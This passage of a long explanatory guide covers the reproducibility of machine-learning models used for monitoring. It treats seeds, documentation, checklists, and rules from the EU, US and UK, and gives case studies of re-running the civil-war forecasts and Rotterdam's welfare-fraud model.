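An authority then has to decide what share of the runs must flag a case before it acts, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might check every patient flagged for sepsis by as few as a fifth of the runs, because a check is quick and a missed case can be fatal. A welfare office should want nearly all the runs to flag someone before it sends investigators to their home.

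Cooper and colleagues propose that the model abstain from classifying a case when the runs disagree too much. They report that this improves accuracy, presumably in part because it removes the hardest cases. Someone still has to handle those cases; for a fishing vessel, an inspector could look at the crew's contracts before deciding whether to board. If the model abstains more often for one group than for another, that group will face more extra checks, so the authority should count abstentions by group.

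When there are more doubtful cases than inspectors can check, an authority that uses a single seed is already choosing among them by lottery without saying so. An open lottery would be fairer, because everyone would know the odds and nobody could pick the seed.

The people on the list should be able to see these figures too. A welfare recipient who learns that only 55 of 100 runs flagged them has a much better argument against an investigation than one who knows only that their score was 0.57.

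## Documentation: what to write down, and what journals and governments require

Seeds, tolerances and flip counts help an outsider only if the authors record them where the outsider will look. Doing this takes perhaps a day while the project is fresh, but two years later it is guesswork, because the person who ran the model may have left and nobody remembers which computer it ran on.

### What the record should contain

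The table lists the entries a re-run needs, with the fishing-vessel model as an example.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who should use the model, and for what | Helping port inspectors choose vessels |
| Forbidden uses | Uses the authors have ruled out | Evidence in court, predicting future offences |
| Data and selection rules | The version of each source, each rule for including cases, and the number left after it | 358 reported cases, 72 of them matched to tracking data |
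| Settings | Every value the program uses, including defaults | Dropping variables with a correlation of 0.75 or more |
| Seeds | Each seed, what it controls, and the random-number generator | Three seeds, each for a full repeat of the procedure |
| Platform | Operating system, processor, and versions of the language and packages | Linux for the published results |
| Run time | Hours and memory on a named computer | Time and memory needed to grow 150 forests |
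| Expected output | Figures and a file of scores that a correct run should produce | 29,734 of 107,381 vessel-years flagged |
| Known differences | What changes on another platform, and by how much | Slightly different predictions on a Mac |

Readers can use a seed to reproduce a run only if they know which generator it was used with. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* rebuilt a published encryption scheme to attack it. The original article did not name its pseudorandom generator or give a complete worked example, so the paper could not establish that its version matched the original byte for byte. It could only test one version that fitted the description.

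Authors should also explain how they chose the seed behind the published figures. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.934 across five training seeds, but its main results table shows seed 69, the best of the five, with 0.961. It discloses this and recommends the average as the figure to expect. Without that note, another researcher who used seed 42 and got 0.929 would probably suspect a mistake in the set-up.

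*What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction* goes further and states that its authors never retried an analysis with another seed after seeing the result. Nobody can verify this, but the commitment is clear enough that a co-author could contradict it. The seed, 20260805, is apparently a date, which looks less hand-picked than 69, although somebody could still try several dates.

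The platform entry has to cover every step, because one project may need several environments. In *Cross-Cohort Transcriptomic Prioritization and Chemical-Provenance Assessment of Asthma Airway-Brushing Genes*, the program that explains the model's predictions used an older version of NumPy than the main analysis did. An incomplete entry slows down outsiders who try to run the code. *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* describes an attempt to run another group's published code by following that group's instructions. The code needed packages the instructions did not list, as well as old versions of Python and of Nvidia's software for graphics cards.

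A documented run time lets an outsider judge whether a laptop is enough or the job needs a rented server. It is also a rough check on a rerun, since a six-hour job that finishes in ten minutes has probably skipped something.

The most useful form of expected output is a file of scores that a program can compare with the new ones. When re-run, the asthma study's saved models reproduced every stored probability to within about 0.0000000000000001, so anyone who gets a larger difference in the same environment knows that something has changed. *Body size, functional form and environmental correlates of maximum longevity*, a study of how long fish live, comes with a "check mode" that stops if a file is missing or a value does not match. The study also tested the checker with a deliberately wrong row count to confirm that it reported a failure. This is a sensible precaution because a faulty checker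 that never reports a failure gives the same result as a project without errors.

### README files, datasheets and model cards

Authors usually divide this record among three kinds of document. A README is a text file at the top level of the code folder. People open it when they are about to run the code, so it is the natural place for the commands to run, the platform, the run time, the expected output and the known differences.

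A datasheet describes a dataset by answering questions about why the data were collected, what they contain, how they were cleaned, what they should not be used for and who maintains them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The datasheet for the fishing-vessel model's data should note that the reported cases depend on where journalists and campaigners have looked.

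A model card describes a finished model's intended and out-of-scope uses and breaks down its performance by group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) introduced the format. An inspector reading the card for the fishing-vessel model should see at once that the model missed more than half of the reported trawlers.

Datasheets and model cards help people decide whether to use a dataset or model, but even an excellent model card can describe a model that outsiders can't run. These documents also repeat facts from the paper and the code, so linking to the program's settings and output files is safer than copying the numbers.

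### Three statements from October 2026

Many papers now include a short statement on reproducibility. Three from October 2026 show how much these statements differ. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) tested models that rank men for HIV testing. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that detects sepsis from the activity of ten genes. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (Hsu and Yu, 2026) used one model to outline brain tumours on scans and others to predict how long the patients would live.

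| | Rahman and colleagues | Kolev and colleagues | Hsu and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Subject to access conditions | Public | Public |
| Seeds | 42 to 46 for the main comparison | 42 throughout | 1337 for outlining tumours, none for survival |
| Special feature | Re-ran selected experiments from a clean copy of the code | List of results that should match exactly and results that may not | Admission that nobody can reproduce the survival results exactly |
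| What a reader can do | Compare each run with its stored result | Tell a rounding difference from a mistake | Re-run the survival models and see how much the results vary |

Rahman and colleagues used data on 4,716 men in 13 European cities. In their main method, each city trained the model on its own records and sent only the updated model to a central server, with random noise added to protect privacy. They listed the software versions and the computer's specifications (one processor core and 4 GB of memory), and explained that each seed controlled the model's starting values, the order of the data, the sampling and the noise. They also published the result of every run and a checksum for every file.

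Running a clean copy exposes missing files, but Rahman and colleagues ran everything in one environment, so this check could not reveal differences between platforms. It also left out some experiments, including the ten conventional models, although one of them had the best accuracy in the paper and took only 1.7 seconds to train.

Files can have matching checksums and still be incomplete. To balance the training data, the team used only 1,179 of the 2,110 men without HIV in the training half. The other 931 were not in the processed files the team had, so it could not train the models on the full half. Saving the discarded rows, or just their row numbers, would have prevented this.

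A description of a method cannot replace the code. For example, Rahman and colleagues' method includes a penalty that keeps each city's model close to the shared one. If a programmer adds the penalty in the usual place, the privacy software discards it without warning, and the program runs a different method from the one in the paper. Nobody would notice from the results, because accuracy in the team's tests was the same with and without the penalty. The team found the problem and documented where the penalty has to go.

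Disclosing the seeds, as this study did, would be a mistake in a real deployment, because anyone who knew the seed for the privacy noise could recalculate the noise and subtract it from the updates. A hospital network that used this method would have to keep that seed secret, so outsiders could expect only similar results, and how similar would depend on the noise. In one version with heavy noise, the model flagged 44 percent of the men with HIV on average, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 27 percentage points.

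Kolev and colleagues' statement is the most helpful to someone whose results differ slightly from the published ones. Given the same seed and software versions, they expect exact matches for the patient counts, the data split, the ten genes and their weights, and the 2,000 random gene sets used for comparison. AUC values may differ in the fourth decimal place, and the ends of confidence intervals in the last reported digit, depending on the linear-algebra library. A reader who gets an AUC of 0.7331 instead of 0.7333 can therefore ignore the difference, but getting nine genes means something is wrong.

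Some details in the list are slightly wrong. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one sepsis patient and one healthy person, that the model ranks correctly. The outside validation group has 28 patients with sepsis and 25 healthy people, which makes 700 pairs. If one pair changes order, the AUC moves by 1/700, or 0.0014, which is more than the statement allows for. Rounding would not change the published AUC of 1.000, because every sepsis patient scored far above every healthy person. But 249 of the random gene sets also reached 1.000, and some of the random sets may have had a smaller gap between the two groups. Rounding could raise or lower that count by one, which would slightly change a p-value that the team expects to reproduce. The statement also doesn't name the linear-algebra library the team used, which a reader who got a different result would want to know first.

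A reader can use all this to confirm that the sepsis model, at its normal threshold, classified 70 of 75 intensive-care patients without an infection as having sepsis. Kolev and colleagues report this poor result themselves, as a warning about models tested only against healthy people.

Hsu and Yu fixed the seeds for the models that outline tumours and switched on the deterministic settings of the graphics-card software. They set no seed for the survival models, apparently did not use the deterministic settings either, and write that the variation between runs is unknown. This affects one of their main findings, that the model using the patient's age was wrong by 252 days on average, compared with 279 days for the model using only the tumour outline. Without knowing how much each figure varies between runs, nobody can tell whether the improvement comes from age or from chance.

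The admission still helps, because a reader who gets 265 days will not waste time looking for a bug and can train each model 20 times to find out whether age really improves the predictions. Hsu and Yu were better placed to do this repeated training, with only 188 patients in the training data. They could also publish the trained survival models.

### REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI

Checklists are meant to make such statements more uniform. The *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (19 researchers in all, including Gundersen), has 32 questions in eight modules for scientific papers that use machine learning. For each question, authors give the section or page with the answer, or explain why they have left it out.

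| Module | Questions | Example of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population that the claim is about |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The exact version of the code |
| Data quality | 7 | The share of missing data |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Which cases were excluded, and why |
| Modelling | 6 | How the authors chose the settings |
| Data leakage | 3 | How they kept related cases out of the test data |
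| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | How they calculated confidence intervals |
| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Where the findings should not hold |

In the reproducibility module, Kapoor and colleagues ask for the data, the code, a README, a script that produces every result, and a description of the computing set-up, including the hardware, operating system, package versions and estimated run time. They call the script a high bar, and accept that authors who use private data or a university computing cluster may not be able to provide one. They do not ask for strict adherence, and suggest that authors and referees decide together which questions apply.

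The leakage module would have been useful for the fishing-vessel model. Authors who fill it in have to justify each variable, which would have drawn attention to the one that counts meetings with known offenders.

None of the 32 questions in REFORMS mentions random seeds, so Hsu and Yu could have completed the whole reproducibility module without noticing that their survival models had no seeds. REFORMS also omits each case's score and known differences between platforms. A team that publishes a monitoring model should document all three.

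TRIPOD+AI is the equivalent for medical prediction models. Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in 2024 to replace the 2015 TRIPOD statement, which was written before machine learning was common in medicine. The new checklist has 27 main items, from the title to the discussion, and applies to both regression and machine-learning models. Researchers who follow it for a sepsis model report how they selected the patients, defined the outcome, dealt with missing data and measured performance.

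The open science section of TRIPOD+AI calls for details of the availability of data and code, so a statement that the code is not available is enough to satisfy the code item. TRIPOD+AI should reduce the problem Johnson and colleagues had with vague selection rules, but a paper can comply fully without giving outsiders anything to run.

### Do checklists change what authors release?

The evidence on whether checklists work is mixed and mostly indirect. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a code-sharing policy in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. But the checklist and the policy were introduced together, and sharing code was becoming more common anyway, so the checklist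 may have contributed little.

A randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* had a less encouraging result. The journal requested a completed checklist, called ARRIVE, for a random selection of papers on animal experiments. Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) found that no paper complied fully with the checklist, whether or not the journal had asked for it. The trial measured reporting rather than code release, so it provides no direct evidence about machine learning, but it suggests that a form nobody checks has little effect.

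This is consistent with Trisovic and colleagues' finding that code from the journals with the strictest rules ran most often. Checklists probably work best as reminders for authors who already intend to share their work, and as requirements for editors to enforce.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for documentation, but as of December 2026 the main ones, which cover "high-risk" systems, do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

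According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists technical documentation and automatic logging among the postponed duties, and medical devices among the regulated products.

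A model like Rotterdam's would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The list also covers systems that evaluate workers, so it would include a rating like the one for Houston's teachers. A sepsis model may fall under the rules for medical devices. The fishing-vessel model is probably not high-risk, because it scores ships and the list mostly concerns decisions about people.

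Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting it on the market. Annex IV sets out the contents, including:

- the intended purpose, and the versions of the system and its software
- the hardware on which the system should run
- the main design choices and what the system optimises
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
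- the tests, with dated and signed reports
- the accuracy for particular groups of people

This covers most of the record described above, except seeds and a file of expected scores. The provider has to keep it for ten years and make it available to national authorities and certification bodies, but not to the public. Authorities can also demand the training data and, if other checks are not enough, the source code. A regulator could therefore re-run a model if it has the staff and the provider has kept a working environment.

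Outsiders get much less. Many high-risk systems will have an entry in a public database, with a brief description of the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A Houston teacher with these rights could learn which factors lowered her score but could not check the calculation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. These logs could supply each case's original score, but the article specifies their contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, a log might record that the model ran without recording every input and score.

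The minimum period for keeping logs is also short, at six months unless other laws require longer. Lighthouse Reports needed two years to obtain Rotterdam's model. If the city had kept logs for only six months, those for the people the model flagged could have been gone long before then. An authority that expects challenges should keep its logs for at least as long as people can appeal.

### The US order on "gold standard science"

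President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* on 23 May 2025. It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, beginning with "reproducible". It also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. This includes any source code for the models.

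As written, this gives outsiders more than the AI Act does, because the material goes to the public. The order also requires staff to get written permission from the head of the agency before withholding models under the part of the freedom-of-information law that protects internal deliberations.

But the order exempts risk models that agencies use to guide enforcement or choose its targets, and most government monitoring models do this. NOAA's system for finding illegal fishing off the West Coast would be exempt, though Watson and colleagues had published its model code years before the order.

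The order might cover a model for one use and exempt it for another. An agency would probably have to publish the fishing-vessel model if it used the model to estimate how common forced labour is and based an import rule on the figure, but it would not have to if it used the model to choose which ships to board. The order covers only material in the agency's possession, so it would not apply to code that a supplier keeps to itself, as SAS did in Houston.

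The executive order makes exceptions for personal data, confidential business information and national security. Like other executive orders, it gives nobody a right to sue if an agency does not comply. Many scientists object that it puts political appointees in charge of deciding whether research meets the standard. An agency could then use a demand for reproducibility to dismiss findings it dislikes, such as a health study whose patient records cannot be public. Having a trusted third party re-run such a study would be a good way to answer that demand.

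### UK government guidance

The UK relies more on guidance for its analysts than on law. *The Aqua Book*, which the Treasury issued in 2015, explains how to check the quality of government analysis. One of its principles is that analysis should be repeatable, meaning that the same inputs and constraints should give the same outputs. It also calls for a named person to be responsible for quality, and for more checking when more depends on the result.

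The government's Analysis Function, which supports analysts across departments, published a strategy for "reproducible analytical pipelines" in 2022. Such a pipeline turns raw data into finished tables with as few manual steps as possible. Under the strategy, analysts should write it in open-source software, keep every version of the code, have a colleague review it and share the code openly where they can.

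A department that follows these instructions should be able to reproduce its own list of flagged cases, and that alone would have helped Amsterdam. Outsiders can do the same only if the department shares its code and data, which it can keep private when it has a reason to.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is a separate scheme for public bodies to publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools they use. The government has made it mandatory for central departments. A published record resembles a model card and covers the tool's purpose, its data and people's role in the decision. A journalist can learn from it that a model exists and which department to ask about it, but cannot use it to run the model.

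### Journals and conferences

Journals could require much more than governments do, because they can refuse to publish, but many require only a statement about availability. *Diagnostics* published Hsu and Yu's paper, which had unseeded models, on 2 October 2026. Four weeks later it published Rahman and colleagues' paper, which had a release with checksums for every file. The difference evidently came from the authors and perhaps the referees.

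Other recent papers contain frank statements about what they share that would not satisfy an outsider. *Testing a Prespecified Matrix Transcriptional Programme in Myeloid Cells* states that its deposited package lacks some large files and so does not permit an exact re-run by itself. *Longitudinally and Vertically Balanced Sparse Indoor Temperature–Humidity Sensing Preserves Threshold-Defined Risk Inference*, a study of greenhouse sensors, makes its raw data and some of its code available only to editors and reviewers. Like the AI Act, this gives access to a few official readers, and everyone else has to trust them. The arrangement is worth more if one of those readers runs the code, but the statement doesn't mention that anyone did.

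Promises to share code on request are unreliable. *Science* began requiring authors to make their data and code available to readers in 2011. Victoria Stodden and colleagues (2018) then asked authors for the data and code behind 204 of its papers. They obtained them for 44 percent of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 percent.

*Nature* also expects authors to share the code behind their main claims, but it allows exceptions, and it published Google's breast-cancer paper without the training code. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but lets them answer "no" on its checklist if they give a reason, so an accepted paper may come with a completed checklist and no code. This is understandable for a conference with thousands of papers, many of them from companies.

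The American Economic Association has one of the strictest policies. Since 2019 its data editor has checked the data and code for accepted papers, and his team runs the code whenever it can get access to the data. Authors must fix any problems before publication. They must also state in a README where each dataset came from and how to obtain it, even if they may not share it. These checks take staff and computing time that a journal publishing many large neural networks might not have. A journal that publishes monitoring models could start with a smaller requirement, which is that someone other than the authors runs the code once on a clean computer and the journal publishes the output.

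## Carrying out an independent re-run

Anyone re-running a published model should decide which numbers to check before running anything, because afterwards it is tempting to check only the numbers that match. Most of the remaining work is record-keeping. The work gets harder once the numbers match, because the files may still contain a serious mistake.

### Choosing the claims and the tolerance

The first step is to list the claims, each with its published figure and a tolerance. For the fishing-vessel model, the list might start with the number of flagged vessel-years. Joo and colleagues flagged 29,734 of 107,381, but these counts include the 53 certified trawlers whose data they could not release, one of which the model flagged. A re-run on the released data should therefore flag 29,733 of 107,328. Someone who skips this subtraction could waste time looking for 53 missing rows.

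The right tolerance depends on whether the attempt re-runs the original code or rewrites it. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to program the methods of 255 papers from scratch without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75 percent of its claims, and as a last resort accepted numbers within 10 percent of the published ones. By these rules he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent. The rules are sensible for a rewrite but much too loose for a re-run. With a 10 percent tolerance, a re-run of the fishing-vessel model could flag almost 3,000 vessel-years too many and still pass.

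It also helps to set a time limit and a rule for which claims to check first. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) allowed 40 hours per paper. They chose which experiments to start with based on how much the paper discussed each one and the order in which they appeared.

### The first run

The first run should use the package exactly as the authors released it, on a clean computer or in the authors' container. The log is worth saving even if the program crashes within seconds. Repairs should be made one at a time in a second copy of the package, with a note of each.

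Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised re-runs of 110 studies through the Institute for Replication, a research network, and reported the results in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. They did not count a wrong file path or a missing package as a failure. This is fair, although installing a missing package can change the results if its version differs from the one the authors used. Any repair that affects a calculation should have its own line in the report.

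While the code runs, the outsider can compare the released output files with the paper. This check takes minutes, needs no computing, and can reveal that a table in the paper did not come from those files. Once the run has produced new scores, the outsider should match cases by their identifiers, not by their position in the file, because a different row order would otherwise look like thousands of errors.

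### When the numbers differ

A re-run can also fail because the person doing it made a mistake, which the order for finding the cause (versions, inputs, seeds, threads, hardware) leaves out. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) had 85 teams try to reproduce the same study and found 29 plain mistakes in 24 teams. Some teams swapped two survey years or copied a line of code without changing the variable's name, and a few pasted the wrong results into the form. A second person should therefore repeat a failed comparison before anyone writes to the authors.

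Writing to the original authors is often worthwhile. In their supplement, Brodeur and colleagues report that somebody contacted or tried to contact the authors for clarification in about 40 percent of the studies, and that the team needed help to reproduce the results in 17 percent. Gundersen and colleagues contacted nobody because they held that the documentation should be enough. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things, so a report should give the results obtained before and after any help.

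Once the results match, the next step is to change the seed and then the platform. One of the teams that Brodeur and colleagues organised used a different version of R from the original study and could not reproduce about half of its main claims, because R's random-number defaults changed in version 3.6.0. No other study's results in the project changed this much with the software version. New defaults have much the same effect as a new seed, so these claims would probably have failed with a different seed even on the authors' own computer.

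### Testing the authors' choices

The last stage is to test whether the results hold under other reasonable analyses of the same data. In the re-runs by Brodeur and colleagues, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The figure fell to 45 percent when teams changed how the outcome was measured, though this is based on only 96 estimates.

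Analysts' choices can matter even more when nobody has fixed the method. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their answers differed even in direction.

With the fishing-vessel model, an outsider could change the correlation limit of 0.75 used to drop variables, or retrain the model without the variable that counts meetings with known offenders. They should settle the full list of changes before making any of them, because somebody who wants a model to fail can keep trying changes until it does. Brodeur and colleagues asked for such plans, but virtually every team that wrote one departed from it, because nobody could tell what the data allowed without opening the files. It is therefore more realistic to write the plan after reading the package but before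 changing anything in it.

### Reporting partial success

Many re-runs end with some results that match, some that don't and some that nobody could test. Brodeur and colleagues graded their re-runs on a ten-level scale from the Social Science Reproduction Platform. Level 1 means there are no data or code, level 5 means the processed data give the published results, and level 10 means the raw data do too.

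The scale mixes up what the authors released with whether it works. A package that contains everything but whose analysis code crashes can be at level 8, while one that reproduces every number from processed data is at level 5. The fishing-vessel model would probably get a 6, even if none of its results matched, because its preprocessing code is public and its raw data are not. The level is useful for comparing many packages, but a reader interested in one model needs a table that lists each claim and whether the result matched exactly, matched within the tolerance, differed or went untested. For the specificity of 0.98, the entry would be "untested, data confidential".

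In a re-run, the number of claims left untested matters as much as the number of results that match the paper. Gundersen and colleagues called a paper a success if every experiment they completed agreed with it, however many they left undone. For one such paper, they had completed one experiment out of ten. In one partial success, one experiment out of 68 agreed, about seven failed and the rest never finished.

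The original authors should see the report before it is published. Brodeur and colleagues received replies from about 95 percent of the authors they contacted, and the institute publishes any response with the report. Disagreement remained over 23 percent of the articles, mostly about whether the extra tests were reasonable. Nobody still disputed that a coding error existed, though some disputed its importance.

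### How re-runs turn out

| Study | What the teams tried | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 studies from 12 journals | 85% reproduced | Journals without a code-sharing policy |
| Breznau and colleagues, with code | 39 teams, one study | 95.7% of results had the same sign and significance, 76.9% were within 1% | 11 of 50 teams, which dropped out |
| Breznau and colleagues, without code | 46 teams, the same study | 89.3% and 48.1% | 3 of 49 teams, which dropped out |
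| Gundersen and colleagues, code and data | 7 AI papers | 6 at least partly reproduced | Experiments that took too long or lacked code |
| Gundersen and colleagues, data only | 15 AI papers | 5 at least partly reproduced | 8 further papers with private data or special hardware |

Brodeur and colleagues say that the 85 percent is probably an upper bound. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and for most of the journals somebody had run the code before publication. The teams usually picked a study from a shortlist of about five, and a quarter of them gave the time needed to reproduce the results as a reason for their choice. Slow code is therefore probably under-represented, which matters when applying the figure to machine learning.

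The same project shows that code can re-run successfully and still contain errors. The teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable with the wrong values. The true number is probably higher, because many packages lacked the raw data or the code used to clean them.

Breznau and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that code helps, because they chose at random which teams got it. The other teams got an anonymised description of the methods and of the direction of the results, without numbers. Most of the teams without code still got the direction right, but that group's estimates were off by 32 percent on average, while those of the teams with code were within 1 percent. A description may be enough to check a general conclusion, but it isn't enough to reproduce a list of flagged cases.

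These results call for some caution. The experiment used a single study, which two of the organisers had already reproduced. The teams with code had to write their own version rather than simply re-run it, so a plain re-run should do better. More teams also dropped out of the group with code than out of the other group. If the weaker ones left, the comparison overstates how much code helps.

The AI figures are much less certain. Gundersen and colleagues started with 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Only seven papers were in the group with code, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from about 42 to nearly 100 percent. For the 15 papers with data only, it runs from about 12 to 62 percent. The main results table also labels only one paper a full success, while the text reports six. Applying the team's rule to the percentages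 in the table gives six, so the table's labels seem to be wrong.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies these two success rates to AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and concludes that the field has become much more reproducible. More sharing very likely helped, but the estimated size of the improvement depends on 22 old papers.

Every re-run failed when the online dataset differed from the one in the paper (five cases) or the paper did not explain how the data were split (four cases). Missing seeds turned up only in papers that were re-run successfully, probably because people notice a missing seed only when they have code to look at, not because seeds don't matter.

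### The civil-war forecasts

In 2016 David Muchlinski and three co-authors reported in *Political Analysis* that a random forest predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, the field's usual method. Their main evidence was a table of 19 outbreaks in Africa, with the probability each model gave to each outbreak. They released their data and code, which the journal checked at submission.

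In 2018 the journal's in-house replicator went through the code line by line. The file that was supposed to contain the table had no country names and 737 rows instead of 19. It marked 21 rows as outbreaks of war, two more than the table had. Nobody could trace the published numbers back to the file.

The code also trained the forest and made predictions on the same dataset, although the paper described a test on new data. It then drew 737 of these predictions at random and paired them with the real outcomes from a second dataset, on Africa. A prediction for one country could be paired with the outcome for another, so the comparison could not measure accuracy.

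In January 2019 the journal published two comments on the paper and a reply from Muchlinski's team, which also released new files. Fleisig, Klein and Sun (2020), in *Assignment 2, Replication and extension of Muchlinski et al. (2016)*, ran the new files for a course. The forest had an AUC of 0.91, as the paper had reported, although the curve printed in the paper implied 0.97. The logistic models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84, slightly better than the paper had reported. At a threshold of 0.5, the forest flagged 10 of 20 outbreaks and the logistic models none. (Syria in 2012 appears twice among the 20 with identical scores, so one row may be a duplicate.)

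The zero for logistic regression is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because it depends on a threshold of 0.5. Wars are rare, so a sensible model gives nearly every country a low probability, and the highest that any logistic model gave to these 20 cases was 0.11. The threshold suits the forest better because the forest produces scores of 0.98. Fleisig and colleagues concluded that the forest's advantage was smaller than the paper claimed, although it still had a higher AUC.

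Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that Muchlinski's team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which is a form of leakage. Suppose a country's economic growth is missing for the year a war began. A program that uses all the outcomes to fill the gap may enter a low figure, because growth tends to be low in war years. The random forest can then use that figure to identify the war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this, the forest no longer outperformed logistic regression.

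| Check | Faults it revealed | Faults it could not reveal, or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Journal's check on submission, 2015 | None that stopped publication | Missed the mismatch between the files and the table |
| Line-by-line reading, 2018 | Wrong output file, test on the training data | Could not show whether a forest would win a fair test |
| Re-run of the new files, 2020 | Wrong curve, smaller advantage | Missed the leakage, because the filled-in values came with the files |
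| Corrected analysis, 2023 | Leakage, no real advantage | Could not show how well either method predicts future wars |

The 2020 re-run was competent, but it could not have found the leakage by comparing numbers, because the leak was in the data and anyone who used the released table reproduced it. Yu Wang, a critic of the paper who had spotted the mismatch in the curve, reproduced the leak when he reused a dataset with filled-in values for his comment. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed it, his best models' lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC.

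### Looking for leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers on civil war and narrowed them down to the 12 that made predictions on separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. The other papers may have been prepared no more carefully, since a leak that doesn't produce an exciting result is easier to overlook. Sharing code and data at least made it possible to find the mistake in the four.

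Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage from reviews in 17 fields, and they regard this count as a minimum. They distinguish eight types of leakage. The last column of the table lists suggested ways to look for each type during a re-run.

| Type of leakage | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | Testing on the training cases | Find out which table the prediction step reads |
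| Preparing all the data together | Filling in missing values before the split | Split first and prepare the training cases alone |
| Choosing variables on all the data | Keeping those that best predict the outcome overall | Repeat the choice on the training cases alone |
| Duplicates | The same case in both sets | Search for identical rows |
| Variables that give away the answer | Blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure | Retrain without the variable |
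| Training on the future | Predicting a war in 2005 from data on 2010 | Train only on earlier years |
| Related cases in both sets | Several samples from one patient | Split by patient |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Compare the selection rules with the paper's claim |

The only way to know how much a leak matters is to fix it and run the model again. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* tested five types of leakage on brain-imaging data. Choosing variables using all the data severely inflated the results, while another type made little or no difference. Leakage did more harm in small samples, which is worrying for a model with 72 known positive cases. The paper also describes a prominent study that predicted suicidal thoughts in young people. Once other researchers removed the leak, the model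 had no predictive power, and the study has since been retracted.

A paper without leakage can still overstate its results. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without a measure of uncertainty. One of them had only 11 outbreaks in its test data. Its model's AUC of 0.85 had a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant advantage over the models it was supposed to outperform.

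### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike a research paper, Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was not meant for outside readers, so Lighthouse Reports had to use freedom-of-information laws to get it. Its journalists contacted dozens of authorities across Europe about similar systems, and only Rotterdam handed over the trained model. The city then accidentally released training data, which made it possible to test the model on real recipients. According to The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its introduction.

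The journalists moved the data to a secure location and consulted privacy experts and lawyers before using them. Lighthouse Reports then worked with the magazine WIRED for six months on a series of articles, and with the local newspaper Vers Beton to find people the model had flagged.

Without the fraud labels, the journalists could only run the trained model, a gradient boosting model with 500 trees, and see how its scores changed with different inputs. They tested every variable both by comparing the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents, and by changing only that variable for everybody.

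The results for parents show why both are necessary. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things that parents have in common, such as past relationships. Somebody with only the list of flagged people could not have separated the effect of having children from the effect of these other things.

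Changing all the variables for Dutch skills from strong to poor had a larger effect, making people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Younger people also scored higher, and age was the most important variable in the model. Yet only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4 percent, were under 27, compared with about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so there was very little evidence to support the higher scores for young people.

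In its own evaluation, the city reported that the model was 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found that about 21 percent of recipients had broken the rules, deliberately or not. If the model raised that rate to about 32 percent, about two thirds of the people it selected for investigation had not broken the rules.

Reading the code revealed a script for testing whether the model selected people of a particular sex, age or district too often. The script could not have been discovered from the model's scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city says that similar internal checks later found bias it could not remove, and that it therefore suspended the model in 2021.

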